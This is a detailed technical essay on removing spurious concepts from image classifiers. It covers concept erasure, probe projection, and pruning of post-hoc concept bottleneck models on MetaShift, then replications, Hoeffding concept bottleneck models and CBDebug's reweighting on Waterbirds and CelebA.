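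For example, in their chest x-rays, the label is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the concept is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. Even a perfect pneumothorax score that ignored tubes would therefore be higher, on average, for images with tubes. Erasure requires the two averages to be equal. If the score separates sick from healthy equally well in both groups, erasure must lower it for every image with a tube by 0.77 (0.88 − 0.11) of the distance between sick and healthy scores.

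Lowering the scores of patients with tubes makes the classifier worse at ranking a sick patient who has a tube above a healthy one who doesn't. Such pairs make up about 39% of all sick–healthy pairs in these data. If the score ranks the sick patient higher 90% of the time among patients with the same tube status, it does so about 62% of the time for these pairs under the normal model of He and colleagues. The classifier would also still count a tube as evidence of health in a target domain where tubes and pneumothorax were unrelated.

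He and colleagues, who work on privacy, propose equalising the averages within each class instead. On the x-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. It requires examples of every combination of label and concept, which the table(dog) training set lacks. If dogs appear in every table picture and in no others, the labels "dog" and "table" coincide, and an eraser fitted on those pictures removes all linear information about tables. The concept labels would have to come from other pictures, as they do for PCBM concept vectors.

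### When the concept detector learns the wrong thing

An older way to erase a concept is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to detect it, project the embeddings onto the subspace perpendicular to the probe's direction, and repeat until no probe can detect the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can fail even when the core and concept features occupy separate coordinates and the concept features alone identify the concept perfectly. A probe trained to maximize the margin between its two classes will still use core features if they separate the hardest examples, because that widens the margin.

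Suppose the first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the concept, so the right direction to remove is (0, 1), but the probe learns (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out that direction moves the point (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and the point (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). The two points had the same core value, but now their core coordinates have opposite signs. A classifier that uses only that coordinate ignored the concept before the projection and depends on it afterward. Further projections can't undo the mixing, and each one that removes a new direction shrinks the embedding, so a long enough series can erase all the information in it.

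Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a sound method should leave unchanged. On a synthetic text task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every strength of correlation. The same happened on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions, except where they had removed the correlation. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic setting, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the input shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the edit.

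Their theory assumes a frozen embedding and a maximum-margin probe, though the experiments relax both assumptions. LEACE avoids the long series of projections. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of the probe method removed 360. PCBM concept vectors have some of the same risk because they also come from a maximum-margin classifier. If most of the 50 dog pictures also show furniture, the "dog" vector will probably tilt towards furniture, and pruning it will remove some of the evidence for tables.

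### Retraining can cost accuracy too

Refitting without the concept worked for the two-score classifier, but it isn't safe in general. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, compare a full model, trained with the spurious feature, with a core model, trained without it. Neither model is pruned. Their setting looks very favourable to removal, because the core features determine the target exactly and the spurious feature is a linear function of them, so it adds no information. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

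In their simplest example the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its target is 2 and its spurious feature is 1. The core model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂, about which it has no evidence. The full model finds a smaller solution, with weight 1 on z₁ and weight 1 on the spurious feature, and this works out as 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is between 0 and 4, that is closer to the truth than 2z₁, and removing the spurious feature raises the error wherever z₂ varies. Outside that range removal helps. (Pruning the full model leaves z₁, which no longer fits the training example. Renormalising doubles it to 2z₁ and so reproduces the core model, though with more training examples the two would usually differ.)

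The general result compares the weights that define the target with the weights that define the spurious feature. Removal hurts if the two sets agree in the same way in directions the training data never covered as in directions it did, and if the full model doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Both conditions depend on the spread of the core features in the test data. Facts about the label and the spurious feature alone therefore can't determine whether removal helps, and even balancing the two so that they are independent in training and test doesn't guarantee that it will.

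Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in small neural networks. In CelebA, with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious feature, removal lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% on people wearing both, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% on people wearing only earrings, so removal clearly improved worst-group accuracy. In a second experiment, removing hair colour made the model rely more on a remaining spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. On a task built from handwritten digits, the gap between the full and core models narrowed as the training set grew, as the theory predicts, so the result matters most when data are scarce.

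### When the concept still predicts the label

So far we have assumed that the dog score is unrelated to tables in the target domain. Suppose instead that it averages a on target tables and −a on everything else. With ρ = 0, the unedited classifier's accuracy is Φ((1 + 2a)/√5), while the pruned one stays at 84%. Pruning therefore helps only when a is below 0.62, about 31% of its source value of 2, so a concept can be less reliable in the target domain than in the source and still be worth keeping. For example, pruning lowers accuracy from 91% to 84% if the association keeps half its strength (a = 1), but raises it from 9% to 84% if the association reverses completely (a = −2).

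It would be better to keep the dog score and give it a weight that suits the target. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes learning how to use spurious features from the predictions of stable ones. The two-score model shows why this can work with unlabelled target pictures. The core score labels them with 84% accuracy. Among the pictures it labels as tables, the dog score averages 0.68a (0.84a − 0.16a), so the editor can solve for a and set the weight to match. This relies on the two scores being independent within each class. At ρ = 0.6 and a = 0, the dog score would average about 0.29 on the supposed tables, and the editor would wrongly conclude that dogs still indicate tables.

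An editor cannot estimate a from source data, so pruning without target pictures is a bet that a is below 0.62. At ρ = 0 the bet is cautious, because pruning gives 84% accuracy whatever a is, and no other weighting guarantees as much if a might be 0. But the 84% assumes that the core score works as well in the target domain as in the source, that its weight has the right sign, and that no other part of the model still carries information about the dog.

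## Experiments with planted companions: MetaShift, human editors and replications

Researchers can test that bet by planting the spurious concept themselves, so they know in advance which concept weight to prune. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran experiments of this kind when they introduced whole-model editing of concept bottlenecks at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

They built ten shifts from MetaShift, using two five-class tasks: one with airplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards, and the other with beaches, computers, motorcycles, stoves and tables. In each shift, one class appears with one companion (dogs, cats or books) in training and a different one in the test. For each shift, they fitted a PCBM on 170 labelled concepts, pruned the companion's weight for the shifted class, and measured accuracy with and without renormalising. They also fine-tuned the model on some target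 pictures and tested it on others. The averages over the ten shifts were as follows.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Most of the PCBM's gain came from renormalising, and pruning alone may have done even less than the table suggests. An appendix gives the result for each shift, and those ten results average 67.7% after pruning, not 68.6%. (The fine-tuned PCBM-h also comes out lower, at 84.5%. The other averages agree to within 0.2 points.)

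| Shifted class and its companion | PCBM, unedited | PCBM, pruned | PCBM, pruned and renormalised | PCBM-h, unedited | PCBM-h, pruned and renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed: dog → cat | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Bed: cat → dog | 68% | 70% | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Table: dog → cat | 52% | 54% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Table: cat → dog | 66% | 70% | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Table: books → dog | 60% | 58% | 78% | 66% | 76% |
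| Table: books → cat | 62% | 68% | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Car: dog → cat | 72% | 72% | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| Car: cat → dog | 62% | 76% | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| Cow: dog → cat | 78% | 75% | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Keyboard: dog → cat | 62% | 58% | 72% | 40% | 56% |

Pruning alone raised the PCBM's accuracy in five shifts, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. The shift that changed the cars' companion from cats to dogs accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gain. The average gain across the ten shifts was 1.9 points with a standard error of 1.7, so these results don't establish that pruning alone helps. Pruning with renormalising raised accuracy in eight shifts and left it unchanged in two. Its average gain was 9.3 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

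The edit helped most in the two shifts where animals replaced books, gaining 18 points in each. It gained 4.5 points on average in the five shifts from dogs to cats, and 11 points on average in the three shifts from cats to dogs. There are too few shifts to tell why these averages differ. The unedited model may lose less when cats replace dogs because a cat still produces some dog score, but the same should be true when dogs replace cats.

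### What these accuracies measure

Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't state whether the accuracies in this experiment cover all five classes or only the shifted one, but the figures suggest only the shifted one. For beds, tables, keyboards and cars with dogs, every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 test pictures. A test on all five classes, with 50 pictures each, would produce steps of 0.4%. The accuracies for cars with cats fit a test set of 39 pictures, and those for cows with cats fit 36. The documentation for Yuksekgonul and colleagues' public code can't confirm this, because it covers the other datasets but not MetaShift or the editing experiment.

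If the accuracies do cover only the shifted class, they can't reveal whether renormalising made the model mistake other classes for it.

Anyone repeating the experiment also has to choose between conflicting descriptions of it. In the main text, the backbone is a variant of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, but in an appendix it is ResNet18, which has 18 layers. The training set has 50 pictures per class in one appendix and 100 in another, and the sparsity penalty's strength is 0.002 in one and 0.05 in the other, though these two values may be on different scales. The appendix with the ten results calls the model "P-CBM", as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did in a 2022 workshop version, so its description may date from earlier experiments.

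### Thirty people choosing what to prune

In practice, an editor may not know which concept is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers who were machine-learning practitioners or researchers to decide which concepts to prune in nine further scenarios. The companions were dogs, cats, snow and household items, such as a lamp beside a painting. They appeared in every training picture of the shifted class but not in the test pictures.

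The models in this study used a CLIP backbone and text concepts from ConceptNet. For each scenario, a volunteer saw the names of the five classes, the name of the shifted class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. Volunteers were asked to remove concepts that might hurt accuracy "in the real world", with the hint that concepts unrelated to the class might be good candidates. They didn't know the planted companion, and they saw no accuracies until they had finished all nine scenarios. On average they pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds.

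The list of concepts may not have included the companion's name. ConceptNet supplied concepts related to the five classes, which were beach, bus, airplane, keyboard and bird when cats accompanied keyboards. Volunteers may have noticed the reliance on cats through related concepts, such as animal parts that ConceptNet connects with birds.

Two comparison methods pruned the same number of concepts from the same ten. Random pruning picked them by chance, and greedy pruning picked them by their effect on target accuracy. The table gives the averages for the PCBM over the nine scenarios. Its last row can be calculated from the other two because each class has the same number of test pictures.

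| Accuracy on | Unedited | Random pruning | User pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shifted class | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| All five classes | 80.3% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| The four other classes | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 79.3% |

Random pruning slightly lowered accuracy on the shifted class, so the volunteers' gain came from which concepts they removed rather than the number. Their edits did not lower average accuracy on the other classes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the shifted class much more than the volunteers did, but lowered it on the other four by more than 5 points, which left overall accuracy slightly below that of the unedited model.

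All 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average over the scenarios. Eight improved it in every scenario, and 26 in at least six. These counts overstate the evidence, because the 270 edits cover only nine scenarios, each with one small set of test pictures. With the scenario as the unit of analysis, the PCBM's average gain is 10 points with a standard error of 2.5, and accuracy rises in all nine.

The gains varied widely between scenarios. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 79%, but accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 42% to 46%. The average gain was 14 points in the five scenarios where the companion was an animal or snow, but 4.5 points in the four where it was a lamp, a clock, a fireplace or a tomato. Pruning among the ten largest weights had limited benefit in those four scenarios. Even greedy pruning, which used the target labels, gained only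 about 6.5 points, so poor judgement by the volunteers explains little of the shortfall. They may still have hesitated to remove related concepts, since a lamp, for example, may look as if it belongs near a painting.

On couches, by contrast, the choice of concepts mattered. Volunteers raised accuracy from 68% to 75%, and greedy pruning raised it to 88%. In three other scenarios the volunteers did better than greedy pruning, which can miss the best set because it picks one concept at a time and never reconsiders.

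### What the residual predictor does to the edit

In the ten shifts with a known companion, pruning and renormalising improved the PCBM by 9.3 points but the PCBM-h by only 5.8. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected the PCBM-h to gain less, because its residual predictor still has access to information about the companion.

In the earlier invented example, the table class has a dog weight of 0.8. If the residual predictor adds another 0.4 to the table output whenever a dog is present, every table in the source data gets that 0.4. After the editor prunes the 0.8 weight and renormalises, the residual predictor still adds 0.4 to the table output for a bed with a dog on it, but not for a table without a dog. Renormalising can't compensate reliably because its scaling factor is calculated without the residual predictor.

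When keyboards appeared with dogs in training and with cats in testing, for example, the unedited PCBM recognised 62% of them and the unedited PCBM-h only 40%, so the residual predictor had apparently made the reliance on dogs worse. Editing the PCBM-h raised its accuracy to 56%, still below the unedited PCBM. Over all ten shifts, the two unedited models were about equally accurate on the shifted class, so the residual predictor, which is meant to recover lost accuracy, recovered none on these pictures.

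Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested how often the residual predictor changes the concept layer's predictions. On the CIFAR benchmarks, it did so mainly when the concept layer was uncertain, and in those cases it corrected mistakes. That is reassuring for pictures from the source domain. After a shift, however, the uncertain cases are likely to include tables without their usual dogs. The residual predictor, which was trained on data in which the dog was always present, then has the most influence on the pictures that the edit is meant to fix.

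The evidence that the residual predictor weakens edits is modest. The 3.5-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of 1.9, and in three of the ten shifts the edit helped the PCBM-h more. In the user study the difference almost disappeared, with pruning gaining 9.9 points for the PCBM and 9.4 for the PCBM-h. The text concepts may explain this, because the residual predictor has less to learn when a concept set already covers most of what the task needs. On CIFAR-100 it added 16 points to the model with labelled concepts but only 9 to the one with text concepts. Volunteers also pruned several concepts at once, and the backbone was different, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the cause.

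### A replication that found no gain

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked three of the original claims. They broadly confirmed that PCBMs preserve the original network's accuracy and can work without labelled concept datasets, but could not reproduce the claim that pruning improves the model.

In their MetaShift experiment, accuracy was 86.37% before editing, 86.39% after pruning and 86.38% after pruning and renormalising. The larger change is equivalent to one picture in 5,000. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% after user pruning, slightly worse than the 74.1% after random pruning. Greedy pruning left it at 74.7%. Their participants took 37 seconds, about as long as the original volunteers.

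Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among the problems they met, and they had to add implementations that the original code lacked. The original code's documentation recommends their replication and calls it very detailed.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. The replication's accuracies before editing, 86% and 82%, are far above the original figures of 66% and 62% for the shifted class. The 82% is close to the 80% that the original models scored on all five classes, which suggests that the replication measured overall accuracy. If so, a gain on one class counts for only a fifth as much, and the original gain of 9.3 points would shrink to 1.9 if the other classes stayed the same. That is still about a hundred times the change that Midavaine and colleagues found.

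The measure makes the user study's results harder to reconcile. If the 8.9-point fall in overall accuracy came entirely from the shifted class, accuracy on that class fell by about 45 points, whereas the original volunteers had raised it by 10.

### Replacing the weights with curves

Bénard and colleagues reran six of the ten shifts in 2026 while comparing a linear layer with their own alternative, the Hoeffding concept bottleneck model (HCBM). It replaces the single weight for each concept and class with a curve. The output for class k is

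zₖ(x) = bₖ + Σᵢ fₖᵢ(uᵢ(x))

Here uᵢ is the score for concept i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training pictures, and fₖᵢ is a function of that score alone. If every function were a straight line, this would be an ordinary linear layer.

To find the curves, Bénard and colleagues first measure how similar a picture is to each concept's name, usually with CLIP. For each class, they then train gradient-boosted trees to separate it from the rest. This builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The resulting model is accurate but hard to interpret because a single tree can combine several concepts.

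The Hoeffding decomposition, a 1948 result from statistics, writes such a function as a sum of parts, with one for each concept, one for each pair of concepts, and so on. There are normally many ways to split a function like this, but the decomposition allows only one because it requires the part for a pair to average zero once either concept's score is known. The part for a pair therefore can't include an effect that belongs to a single concept.

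Bénard and colleagues keep only the single-concept parts that account for most of the variation in the class output, then refit the model with those concepts. If more than 80% of a curve's movement in the first fit was in one direction, they force the curve to move only in that direction. Finally, they shift every curve so that it equals zero at a score of 0 and put the difference into the intercept. To prune a concept, the editor replaces its curve with zero.

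For the MetaShift rerun, they limited both models to about ten concepts per class. They pruned the spurious concepts for the shifted class without renormalising or retraining, and measured accuracy over all five classes. The linear model's average fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, and the HCBM's fell from 84.8% to 83.1%.

In the most dramatic case, beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test. The accuracy for each class was as follows.

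| Class | Linear, unedited | Linear, "cat" pruned | HCBM, unedited | HCBM, "cat" pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Bed | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| Car | 93% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Cow | 94% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Keyboard | 92% | 98% | 85% | 90% |

The linear model recognised 78% of the beds in the test pictures, which show beds with dogs, before the edit and none after it. Bénard and colleagues conclude that it had relied entirely on the association with cats. That can't be quite right, because a model that needed a cat to recognise a bed would have failed on these pictures before the edit.

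The "cat" weight must therefore have been adding something to the bed output even when there was no cat. Part of this may have come from the dogs, if they raise the cat score, and part was probably constant. Bénard and colleagues note that CLIP's similarity scores typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so a picture without a cat still gets a positive cat score. Suppose that score is 0.14 without a cat and 0.24 with one, and that the weight is 30. The cat term then adds 4.2 to the bed output without a cat and 7.2 with one, so only 3.0 depends on the cat. Training will have set the intercept to allow for the other 4.2, and pruning removes that 4.2 from every picture's bed output. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 shrinks the constant part but doesn't remove it, because most pictures score above the minimum.

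An HCBM is less prone to this problem because its curves are often nearly flat until a score passes some threshold. If a bed without a cat falls on the flat part, the curve contributes almost nothing there, so replacing it with zero has little effect. The linear model might also have stayed accurate after the edit if Bénard and colleagues had added the lost average back to the intercept. The rerun doesn't include that correction, so it can't separate the benefit of using curves from the benefit of zero being a sensible replacement value. Bénard and colleagues give a similar explanation for Waterbirds, where they attribute similar failures to bad calibration after removing concepts without retraining.

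They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 with no distribution shift, deleting positive concepts that looked plainly irrelevant to their class, such as "fender" for dogs. Deleting 13 concepts lowered the linear model's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while deleting five lowered the HCBM's from 96.2% to 95.1%. The linear model lost about 0.9 points per deleted concept and the HCBM about 0.2, though this comparison is loose because the number of deletions differed.

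After pruning, the HCBM still recognised 82% of the beds, which is better than none but down from 87% before the edit. Its overall accuracy stayed at 91.2% only because it recognised more keyboards. Over the six shifts, pruning raised its overall accuracy once, by 0.4 points, and lowered it four times. Pruning did the HCBM little harm, but an editor who wanted higher accuracy in the target domain would have done better to leave the model alone.

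### What could reconcile the results

The rerun uses six of the original shifts, so we can compare the effect of pruning without renormalising in each. The original figures are for the shifted class, and the rerun's are for all five classes.

| Shift | Yuksekgonul and colleagues, PCBM | Bénard and colleagues, linear | Bénard and colleagues, HCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed: cat → dog | +2.0 points | −14.2 points | 0 |
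| Bed: dog → cat | 0 | −14.4 points | −2.2 points |
| Table: books → cat | +6.0 points | 0 | −0.6 points |
| Table: books → dog | −2.0 points | −1.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Table: cat → dog | +4.0 points | −5.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Table: dog → cat | +2.0 points | −6.0 points | −5.6 points |

The models or the edits must have differed between the two columns for linear models, because the difference in measure doesn't explain the gap. A 2-point gain on beds would become a gain of 0.4 points over all five classes, but the reported result is a loss of 14.2.

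One likely difference is how much weight the editor deleted. Bénard and colleagues, citing the replication, report that a PCBM for CIFAR-10 had about 500 non-zero weights, or about 50 per class. If the replication's MetaShift models spread their weight as widely, the companion might account for around 2% of the class's total. Pruning it would change very little, and renormalising would multiply the other weights by only 1.02. That would produce the flat results of 86.37%, 86.39% and 86.38%. With only ten concepts per class, the same companion could account for a large share, and deleting it could leave the model unable to recognise the class. The sparsity penalty controls this spread, so it matters that the original appendices give two conflicting values for it.

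A very small weight is the simpler explanation for why the replication found no change, because pruning alone left accuracy just as flat. The other possibility is that renormalising corrected the classification of some pictures of the shifted class but caused as many errors on the other pictures.

The sign of the concept scores probably also helps explain why the user studies conflict. Pruning a positive weight lowers the class's output on every picture where that concept's score is positive, and leaves the other classes' outputs unchanged. So if the scores of the pruned concepts are all positive, pruning alone cannot raise accuracy on the shifted class, whichever concepts a person chooses. Greedy pruning cannot raise it either, and may lower it unless the procedure is allowed to stop. CLIP's similarity scores are usually positive. The original study used text concepts with CLIP, and the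 replication, which set out to repeat it, probably did too.

The replication fits this account well, since user, random and greedy pruning all lowered accuracy by similar amounts. In the original study, accuracy on the shifted class rose by 10 points, which doesn't fit if the edit was pruning alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the edit in the user study only as pruning, but they may also have renormalised the weights, or centred the scores so that many were negative. Renormalising would explain the whole pattern, because it replaces each deleted score with the average of the kept ones. This helps when people delete concepts that score low on the target pictures, and has almost no effect on average when the choice is random.

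The labelled concepts in the original ten shifts differ in that their vectors come from boundaries between pictures with and without a concept. Their scores can therefore easily be negative, and pruning alone can sometimes help, which is consistent with the small and uneven gains in that experiment.

The models may also have differed in how much they needed correcting. When beds appeared with cats in training and dogs in testing, the original PCBM scored 68% before editing, the later linear model 78% and the HCBM 87%. A stronger backbone can give the core concepts clearer scores, so that the model relies less on the companion. An edit that removes little reliance on cats can't improve the score much, but it can still upset the balance between the classes.

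Researchers could test these explanations without new photographs. For each edit, they could report the share of the class's weight that the pruned concepts held, those concepts' average scores on the source pictures, and the accuracy of every class before and after. Repeating the bed experiment with the intercept correction would be especially informative. If the model then classified most of the beds correctly, the fall to 0% was a calibration error. If it didn't, the linear model depended on the cat score in a way that a constant can't replace, perhaps because that score also responded to dogs.

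## Benchmark tests of removal with and without retraining

The planted companions in the MetaShift experiments affected one class at a time. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious concepts are tied to both classes, so removing them changes both outputs. Enouen and Galhotra tested removal on these two benchmarks and on the COCO version of MetaShift (cats against dogs, indoors or outdoors). They also retrained the edited models to separate the effect of removal from that of retraining.

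### Six students and a language model as editors

The tests used two models, PIP-Net and a PCBM with a CLIP backbone. Each unit in PIP-Net responds to a recurring kind of image patch, such as part of a wing or a clump of bamboo, and the model scores a class by adding up the units' activity. PIP-Net used about 100 to 200 concepts and the PCBM about 10 to 30.

Six graduate students in computer science marked the concepts that looked spurious. For the PCBM they read the concepts' names, and for PIP-Net they looked at the ten patches that activated each unit most. Enouen and Galhotra trained each model three times from different random starting points, and two students edited each copy. On Waterbirds, the two students' average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net and 51.4% for the PCBM. On MetaShift, it was 82.4% for PIP-Net and 44.8% for the PCBM. It is probably easier to see that a patch misses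 the bird than to judge from a name whether a concept is spurious.

In a second experiment, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students as editor of the PCBM. The prompt defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might accompany the label only because of how the dataset was collected. GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts as spurious than the students did on average.

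The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. "Removal" means setting the marked concepts' weights to zero. CBDebug is Enouen and Galhotra's own retraining method.

| Model, dataset and editor | Unedited | Removal only | Removal, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds, students | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |
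| PIP-Net, MetaShift, students | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |
| PCBM, Waterbirds, students | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |
| PCBM, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| PCBM, MetaShift, students | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| PCBM, MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |
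| PCBM, CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |

Removal without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly on both datasets and lowered the PCBM's worst-group accuracy in all five comparisons. Most of these changes are small relative to the spread in results. Over six sessions on three trained copies, PIP-Net gained 2.5 points on Waterbirds, about 1.4 standard errors, and the PCBM lost 11.9 points with student editors, about 1.8 standard errors. The PCBM's fall to 2.5% with GPT-3.5 as editor is far too large to be due to chance.

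On CelebA, removal cut the PCBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. About 85% of the people in CelebA have dark hair, so the edited model must have labelled at least three quarters of the dark-haired people blond. Before the edit, the model's few concepts for dark hair included "male face", "blackness", "box" and "building". With so few concepts, deleting "male face" could easily have left the dark-hair output lower than the blond output.

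The Waterbirds results with GPT-3.5 suggest something similar. Worst-group accuracy was close to zero in every run, but average accuracy after removal was 64.6% with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. That would make sense if the classifier predicted "landbird" for almost every picture in some runs and "waterbird" in others, because landbirds make up more than three quarters of the pictures.

### Why ordinary retraining brings the background back

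Ordinary retraining refits the PCBM's linear layer on the same source data without the marked concepts. It repaired most of the damage that removal had done, and on Waterbirds and CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy above the unedited model's. But it also introduced new background concepts. In one Waterbirds model, "forest" and "tree" were among the main concepts for landbirds. After the editor deleted both and the layer was refitted, "bamboo" appeared among the top five. For waterbirds, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

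This happens because the editor sees only the concepts that the model currently uses, while the refit can choose from the whole bank, which holds more than 500 concepts for Waterbirds. The training pictures still show water behind 95% of the waterbirds, so any unused concept that responds to water predicts the label as well as the ones the editor deleted. Marking every background concept in the bank would stop this substitution, though the remaining bird concepts could still carry some information about the background.

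PIP-Net has even more ways to relearn a spurious correlation, because retraining adjusts the whole network and its units can come to respond to different patches. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.5% after ordinary retraining, slightly below the 74.4% from removal alone. Enouen and Galhotra take this as a sign that the network relearned the correlation, but the difference is too small to establish that.

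### Reweighting and altering the training pictures

CBDebug changes the source data in three steps before retraining. First, it runs every training image through the model and records the scores, v, of the concepts that the editor rejected. These scores estimate how strongly each image shows the spurious concepts, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.

The next step gives each picture a weight that reduces the association between v and the class label y. CBDebug makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random, which breaks the association, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs (y, v) from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

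u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose a kind of pair makes up a share p of the real data and a share q of the shuffled data. The best possible estimate is η = q/(p + q), which gives a weight of q/p. For example, waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of the real Waterbirds training set. Waterbirds appear in 23.2% of the images and land backgrounds in 74.1%, so shuffling would raise the share of waterbirds over land to 0.232 × 0.741, or 17.2%. The ideal weight for these pairs is therefore about 15.

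The next table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug assigned in one student's session.

| Group | Training pictures | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug correctly raised the weights of the two rare groups, waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, and lowered the weight of waterbirds over water. These changes were too small, presumably because the concept scores measure the background imperfectly. CBDebug also slightly raised the weight of landbirds over land, which it should have lowered. Before reweighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds were over water. After reweighting, the shares were about 61% and 12%, whereas ideal weights would have made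 them equal.

Reweighting gives 56 pictures a lot of influence, which can make training unstable. The last step therefore alters pictures that fit the old pattern. The lower a picture's weight, the more likely CBDebug is to alter it. For a PCBM, it blends 75% of the original picture with 25% of a generated image of a rejected concept, such as bamboo, and keeps the label. For PIP-Net, it pastes patches of rejected concepts onto the picture. Because it picks the concept at random, it may also blend a lake into a picture that already shows a waterbird on water, so this step weakens the association but doesn't reverse it.

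For the PCBM, CBDebug then refits only the linear layer. On Waterbirds with student editors, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9%. Reweighting alone reached 55.6%, while altering pictures alone left it at 25.9%, so reweighting evidently produced the gain, as it did on CelebA. There, reweighting alone reached 53.3% and the full method 51.3%. Worst-group accuracy improved on CelebA, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Altering pictures contributed more on MetaShift and with PIP-Net.

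On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven spurious features such as rulers and ink marks, Enouen and Galhotra measured how often the PCBM ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one. The unedited model did so 39.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Removal with GPT-3.5 as editor gave 41.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, and CBDebug gave 58.0%.

Information about which concepts to reject seems to have helped CBDebug. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, it reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 75.4% for Learning from Failure, which estimates from the course of training which pictures break the spurious pattern. ProtoPDebug, which was designed for networks like PIP-Net and penalises units for responding to rejected patches, reached only 71.6%, no better than the unedited model.

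CBDebug uses no target data, but it needs at least a few counterexamples to upweight. Its results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points on the PCBM's 51.9%, so a single run could produce much less than the average gain.

### What goes wrong when the background weights are deleted

Bénard and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with the same concept bank and a limit of about ten concepts per class. They compared a linear model with their HCBM, which uses a curve for each concept instead of a weight. The HCBM's concepts for each class included four about birds, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body", and six that they counted as background, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree". They tested both deleting the background concepts without retraining and retraining the model on only the bird concepts. The overall figure in the table weights the four groups equally.

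| Model and edit | Landbird over land | Landbird over water | Waterbird over land | Waterbird over water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited | 99.7% | 61.2% | 22.1% | 88.3% | 67.8% |
| Linear, background deleted | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 99.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
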